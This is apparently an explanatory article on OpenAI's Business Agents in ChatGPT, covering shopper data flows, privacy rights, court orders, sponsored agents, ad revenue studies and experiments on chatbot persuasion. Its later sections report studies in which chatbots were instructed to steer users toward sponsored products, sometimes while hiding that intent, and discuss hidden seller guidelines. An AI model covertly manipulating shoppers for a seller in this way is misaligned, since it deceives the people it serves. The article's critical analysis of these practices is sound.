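Maya, an invented shopper, is looking for a wedding present. She uses a free ChatGPT account and reaches the mug shop's agent through its profile rather than an ad. The shop also advertises in ChatGPT, so it has the pixel on its website and reports each step of a purchase. Maya hasn't refused any cookies.

| Step | What OpenAI knows | What the shop knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
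| Maya asks ChatGPT for ideas and opens the shop's profile | Her question, her account and the profile she opened | Nothing about her, though its counts of mentions and profile views may rise |
| She asks the agent about blue mugs and mentions that the bride hates coffee | The whole chat | No messages, only usage trends |
| She follows the agent's link to a mug | The page she opened | A visit to that page, an IP address and probably that it came from ChatGPT |
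| She puts two mugs in the basket | The mugs and their price | The mugs and their price, still without her name |
| She enters her details and pays $36 | The order and hashed versions of her name and email address | The order and her name, address and email address |
| She emails the shop about a chipped mug | Nothing | Her complaint |

The shop has Maya's address but doesn't know about the bride. OpenAI may know both why she wanted the mugs and that she bought them. It could connect the order to her account by matching the hashed email address, if she uses the same one for ChatGPT and the shop. There is no evidence that OpenAI connects orders to agent chats this way, but it would have the data to do so.

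Without a pixel, OpenAI normally can't see what Maya does after she clicks. But if she opens the shop's website in the ChatGPT app's built-in browser, OpenAI may collect browsing data directly, depending on her settings.

The shop could learn more from the chat if OpenAI connects agents to outside services, which its service terms already allow. To check live stock, an agent would have to query the shop's system about a particular mug. The shop could then see that someone wanted that mug just then, though it wouldn't need to know who. Looking up an order would reveal more, because the agent would have to send an order number or a name, presumably with Maya's approval.

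### What shoppers can refuse

ChatGPT's settings control what OpenAI does with a chat, but they can't stop a shop from collecting data on its own website. On that site, the pixel treats everyone as having consented unless the shop changes that setting or the pixel finds an earlier refusal. If the shop passes on a refusal, the pixel deletes its two cookies and stops sending reports. OpenAI tells advertisers to inform customers and obtain consent where the law requires it, but a shopper can't easily tell whether a shop has done so.

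An ad blocker will often stop the pixel. Using different email addresses for ChatGPT and for shopping makes matching harder, although OpenAI may still be able to match a phone number or name. Shoppers also have to give a shop their address if it is delivering a parcel.

The Marketing Privacy setting covers only OpenAI's advertising for its own products on other companies' sites. For that advertising, OpenAI shares cookie identifiers, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers with partners such as social networks. It doesn't share conversations with them. Turning the setting off is reasonable, but that doesn't stop the mug shop from reporting an order to OpenAI.

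Shoppers can also give the shop information themselves, by creating an account, filling in a form or emailing a screenshot of the chat. The shop's privacy policy then applies to that information. If Maya later deletes her ChatGPT account, the shop still has her emails and her order.

### Courts and government requests

OpenAI can disclose chats when the law requires it. Under the privacy policy, OpenAI may also give personal data to government authorities or other third parties to prevent fraud, protect people's safety or defend its own rights. It may also do so if it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. The policy doesn't exempt conversations with businesses.

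A lawsuit could let a business read a chat that it can't see in Business Hub. If a customer sues the mug shop because its agent wrongly told her that a glaze was lead-free, the chat is central evidence. In US civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, so the shop could ask her to hand over the chat from her account. It could also subpoena OpenAI for a copy, though OpenAI might resist. If she deleted the chat after deciding to sue, the court could penalise her for destroying evidence.

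A court can also stop OpenAI from deleting the chats of people who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep much of what it had already saved.

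In November 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Those conversations predate Business Agents, but the case shows that a court order can override OpenAI's 30-day limit for deleting chats. Leaving a detail out of a chat therefore protects a shopper against future disclosure better than deleting the chat later.

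### Privacy rights in the United States

Many US privacy rights come from state law, so a shopper's rights depend largely on where they live. Depending on the state, they can ask OpenAI to give them a copy of their data, correct it or delete it, either through its privacy portal or by email. In some states they can appeal if OpenAI refuses.

OpenAI says it doesn't sell personal data, but acknowledges that some state laws classify what it shares with its marketing partners as "targeted advertising". People can opt out of this in their account or with Global Privacy Control, a signal their browser sends to every website they visit, instructing it not to sell or share their data. Companies covered by California's privacy law have to respect that signal too, so it may also limit what a large retailer passes to OpenAI.

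Small shops often fall outside such laws. California's generally applies to companies that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing consumers' data. A small pottery probably meets none of these conditions. Asking OpenAI to delete a chat doesn't affect the shop's records, so customers of a larger shop have to send it a separate deletion request.

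Shoppers could also help answer some open questions about agent chats by requesting a copy of their data. Someone in California could talk to an agent, buy something from the shop and then ask OpenAI for everything it holds about them. OpenAI would normally have 45 days to reply and might be able to extend that by another 45. If the reply included the agent chat and the order, it would confirm that OpenAI stores both and can connect them to the same person. If the order were missing, OpenAI might still hold it in a form that it doesn't link to the account.

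OpenAI's notice that businesses can't read agent chats also gives shoppers some protection, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about privacy, as it did with BetterHelp. If businesses could read the chats, the notice would be strong evidence against OpenAI.

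## Paid promotion and the agent's interest in a sale

Companies can publish a Business Agent for free, but they can also pay OpenAI to bring shoppers to it. Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying at the launch that a business can sponsor its agent and use it as "the destination for ChatGPT Ads". Clicking such an ad starts a chat with the seller's agent, while an ordinary ad opens the seller's website.

### From the ad to the agent

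ChatGPT shows ads below its answers, on separate cards marked as sponsored. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that the official documentation of other AI assistants also describes labelled, visually separate ads. Only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans see ads in ChatGPT, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

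Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a wedding present under $50. ChatGPT suggests three shops, and below the answer is an ad for the mug shop, which isn't one of them. The user can open the profile of a shop ChatGPT picked and chat with its agent, or click the ad and chat with the agent of the mug shop, which paid to appear there. The two chats may look much the same. OpenAI labels both as the business's own, but it is unclear whether a chat that began with an ad also stays marked as sponsored.

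Sponsored agents seem to conflict with some rules in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November. One bans ads that link directly to "messaging chats or groups", and a sponsored agent is a chat, though OpenAI probably meant outside services such as WhatsApp. Another bars ads from imitating ChatGPT in a way that could make users think the ad is part of the product. A Business Agent shares ChatGPT's window and chat format by design, so shoppers depend heavily on the label to tell the two apart.

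OpenAI also reviews an ad's text, pictures and landing page before the ad can run. Reviewing an agent in advance is harder because it writes a new reply to every question. OpenAI could test the agent with sample questions and then monitor real chats. It promises to keep monitoring ads after approval but doesn't explain in the policy how this works for agents.

The same policy keeps ads out of conversations about personal vulnerability, including grief, relationship distress and serious financial hardship. This list is broader than the examples OpenAI gave in February and should cover many conversations about divorce or debt. Someone who asks about a mattress cover for a father with dementia shouldn't see a mattress shop's ad, though they could still reach the shop's agent through its profile.

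It is unclear how OpenAI charges for sponsored agents. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, for ordinary ads, the largest account with public costs paid $1.72 per click. If a click to an agent costs the same and the mug shop makes $6 on each mug, about 29 of every 100 people who click would have to buy a mug for the shop to break even. A mattress shop that makes $300 per sale would need only one buyer for every 174 clicks.

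### What the ads earn

Even one buyer in 174 may be too high an estimate. In a working paper dated October 2026, Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management found that, in US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue on average, 64% less than the $2.45 from a Google search ad.

*ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), a press release from Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, reports that 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% for Google. If those rates cover the same visits as the revenue figures, the average order was worth about $240 from ChatGPT and $210 from Google, so the problem is that few people buy, not that buyers spend less.

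The press release leads with a more dramatic comparison, in which a dollar spent on ads brings in $0.52 of revenue from ChatGPT and $3.40 from Google. This is less reliable than the comparison per visit, because Kaiser and Schulze had the shops' own data on visits and sales, but the $0.52 depends on the $1.72 click price, which comes from one account. *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* (Southern, 2026) also notes that the figure per dollar is an estimate. If advertisers typically paid half as much per click, they would get about $1.03 per dollar, still less than a third of Google's figure.

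The study covers 1,898 online shops and nearly ten billion visits, but its analysis of ads includes only 387 websites, and only 102 of those had complete revenue data. Of these 102 advertisers, 82% got no purchases from their ChatGPT ads, but many of them may have had few clicks. An advertiser with 50 visits and the average conversion rate of 0.37% has an 83% chance of selling nothing. At Google's conversion rate, the chance would still be about 56%.

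Some of the gap may also arise because people click at different stages of shopping. Someone who searches Google for a particular tent may be ready to buy it, while someone asking ChatGPT about camping may only be starting to look. If that person buys the tent a week later directly from the shop's website, the shop may not credit the ad with the sale. The paper is still under review.

The data end on 22 August, before OpenAI began testing sponsored agents, so they don't show how well those agents sell. But the data do suggest why OpenAI would want to try them, since shoppers who can ask about sizes and delivery before visiting a shop's website may be more likely to buy once they get there. The agent also adds a step, though, and some people will get their answer and leave.

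OpenAI needs its ads to earn more. According to the paper, the company makes about $1 a year from ads per free user but spends about $5 running the models for that user. Its projections for 2030 imply about $40 in ad revenue per free user. Schulze writes that OpenAI could make ads more effective by building them into ChatGPT's answers, but that it might lose users' trust by doing so. Sponsored agents are a possible compromise, because the seller gets a conversation with the shopper while the ad stays outside the answer.

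*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI companies balance ads and subscriptions, says that people worried about privacy may withhold details an assistant needs. For example, a shopper who doesn't mention their dog's allergy may get a poor recommendation. OpenAI's promise that businesses can't see chats could therefore help sellers as well as shoppers.

### Do ads change ChatGPT's own answers?

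OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Claiming a profile isn't supposed to affect a business's visibility either. So paying to promote its agent shouldn't make a company more likely to appear in the answer above its ad.

In March, about six weeks after it began testing ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It gave no figures and didn't explain what it measured. Trust also isn't a good test of independence, because people may keep trusting an answer if they can't tell that an advertiser influenced it.

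Kaiser and Schulze provide some outside evidence about how visits and purchases changed after ads arrived, but not about how ChatGPT's answers changed. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, and EU users saw none until 24 August, so the researchers used the EU as a control group. They also compared ChatGPT's unpaid links with Google's for the same shops, which removes the effect of events such as a sale that brings in more visitors from both. After ads arrived, ChatGPT sent shops an estimated 6 to 8% fewer visitors through unpaid links. Those who came were as likely to buy as before.

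The fall doesn't show that ChatGPT favoured advertisers. People may have clicked an ad when they would otherwise have clicked an unpaid link, or used ChatGPT less for shopping. Researchers would need ChatGPT's answers as well as the visit data to tell these explanations apart.

A more direct test would follow a group of shops that start advertising and a similar group that don't. Researchers would ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after the ads begin, using accounts that can see ads, and count how often it recommends each shop. The second group would help separate the effect of advertising from that of any model update OpenAI might make in the meantime, which could change the answers about both groups.

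Because ChatGPT's answers vary, the test would have to be large. If ChatGPT names a shop in 40% of answers, researchers would need roughly 1,500 answers before and 1,500 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. They should also check how favourably ChatGPT describes each shop, since an advertiser could be described more favourably without being named more often. No outsider appears to have run such a test.

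### What a seller can tell its agent

ChatGPT and a Business Agent can give different advice even if both are factually accurate. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as an adviser that bases its answers on what helps the user most. The agent answers for the seller, using what OpenAI describes to businesses as "guidelines you control".

OpenAI's Business Agents policy limits those guidelines. For example, Constantin reported that it bans pressure tactics. A shop therefore presumably can't tell its agent to warn every customer that only two mugs are left when there are 200 in stock. It is less clear whether the agent may mention a real deadline, such as a sale that ends tonight. Shoppers would find the deadline useful to know, but an agent that repeated it in every reply would be pressuring them.

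OpenAI's commerce policies prohibit merchants from misrepresenting a product's origin, condition or key characteristics. OpenAI also bans ads that contain false endorsements or unfounded comparisons with other companies' products.

None of these rules clearly stops a shop from steering customers towards its most profitable products. The tent maker could write, "If both tents would suit the customer, recommend the $300 one." The agent could follow this guideline without lying to or hurrying anyone. Human salespeople often do the same, and a shop is entitled to decide what to promote. But a shopper who asks which tent is best for them probably expects an answer based on their needs, and can't see the guideline.

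### Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well this kind of steering works. It reports two randomised experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

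Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The table's last column shows the average share of the books each participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
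| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Using a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the effect was large when the researchers instructed the model to persuade. This suggests that a company's guidelines matter much more than whether shoppers are talking to an agent.

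The models rarely invented facts about books, so rules against false claims wouldn't cover most of what they did to promote the sponsored ones. Mostly they praised the sponsored books, related them to the participant's tastes and wrote 67 more words about them on average, while describing the other books flatly or with caveats. Participants chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model played down the alternatives, though this doesn't prove that playing them down caused the choice.

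Labels clearly didn't eliminate the persuasion, but they may have reduced it somewhat. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The labeled and unlabeled groups also took part in separate experiments, one in January and one in February, which makes the comparison less reliable.

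The 35.1% may also understate how many people noticed the labels. Participants were asked about bias, and someone who saw a "Sponsored" label might not have considered it bias.

Participants didn't seem to regret their choices much. They could swap the book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep it as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots, compared with one point in the search group. But the book cost participants nothing. People spending their own money on a $300 tent might resist persuasion more, or they might rely on the agent more because the choice is harder.

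### Does it help to know that the agent works for the seller?

Participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues used what looked like a general shopping assistant, so the experiment isn't a close match for a Business Agent, whose label names the company it speaks for. A shopper talking to the tent maker's agent already knows that it will recommend one of the maker's tents. The findings apply better to steering shoppers toward particular products in a company's range, because the label doesn't show which tent the maker most wants to sell.

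In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested which kinds of disclosure reduce a chatbot's influence on people's views. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. The bot shifted participants' views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

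The AI label probably failed because it was redundant. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. OpenAI requires agents to disclose that they are AI. This rule is therefore unlikely to protect shoppers from a sales pitch, though it's still useful for other reasons.

Naming the seller should help more, since shoppers then know whose interests the agent serves. But it probably helps less than showing the instructions did in the experiment, because shoppers already expect a shop to want a sale, and the name doesn't reveal how the agent will try to persuade them. The experiment was also about politics, and people may react differently to a campaign than to a shop.

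OpenAI could go further by showing shoppers any guideline that affects recommendations. The tent maker's agent might display the line "This business asks its agent to recommend the $300 tent first." Companies would dislike this, but it would give shoppers the kind of information that halved the effect in the experiment.

There is still a good case for labelled agents. Shoppers can discount advice from a known seller, as they would in a physical shop, but they can't do that with a recommendation they wrongly believe to be neutral. The agent may also have better information than ChatGPT about the seller's warranty or stock. An openly labelled agent is a much better way for businesses to sell things with AI than paying for a place in ChatGPT's answers.

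Critics worry that shoppers will extend their trust in ChatGPT to the seller. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* argues that the line between recommendation and promotion matters more in a chatbot than on a search page, because a chatbot "speaks with one voice". The article discusses ads near ChatGPT's answers, but the concern applies at least as strongly to agents. A shopper may have used ChatGPT for homework and medical questions for years before the tent maker's agent talks to them in the same window. They may also take ChatGPT's mention of the shop as an endorsement of whatever the shop's agent tells them.

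This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with Business Agents. Researchers could randomly assign shoppers to use the same agent either in ChatGPT or on the shop's website, then compare how often the two groups follow its advice. If people follow it more in ChatGPT, the setting is adding credibility that the seller hasn't earned.

One study found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Shoppers can ask for information in a form that is harder to slant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) later tested this with twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products. The most effective short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. The conversations were simulated, so the results don't show how real shoppers would choose.

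A shopper who asks the tent maker's agent for a table of weights, prices and warranties might find that the $220 tent is good enough, but the table would still leave out the rival's tent.

### US rules on advertising and bots

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes the commission's 2015 policy on applying this ban to ads that don't look like ads. Under that policy, such ads are deceptive if they mislead people into believing the ads are independent, impartial or from someone other than the advertiser.

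ChatGPT's labelled ad cards seem designed to meet this standard. Under the same policy, an advertiser can't use a misleading ad to get a click and correct the impression afterwards. A sponsored agent therefore needs a clear label on the ad itself, even if the chat that follows names the seller. If OpenAI let undisclosed payments influence ChatGPT's answers, it would probably be breaking the same rule, and its public promise of independence would strengthen the case against it.

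The rule doesn't require sellers to be impartial. An agent that openly speaks for the tent maker can recommend the maker's tents, as long as it doesn't mislead people. A court or the commission could still object to a true statement that creates a false impression. For example, the maker could be in trouble if the agent calls the $220 tent "fine for dry weather" when it is just as waterproof as the $300 one.

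State laws on bots mostly concern whether people know they are talking to a machine. California's bot disclosure law, which ConductAtlas lists among the rules relevant to AI personas, prohibits concealing that a bot is a bot to deceive someone in the state into a purchase. Clear disclosure protects the business from liability under that law. Utah's AI law requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. Business Agents that follow OpenAI's rule should satisfy both laws.

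These laws don't require a business to reveal its guidelines. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about advertising and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI says it already doesn't show ads to users who tell it they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. But a teenager could reach an agent through a business's profile if OpenAI allows it, and the agent would have the same interest in a sale.
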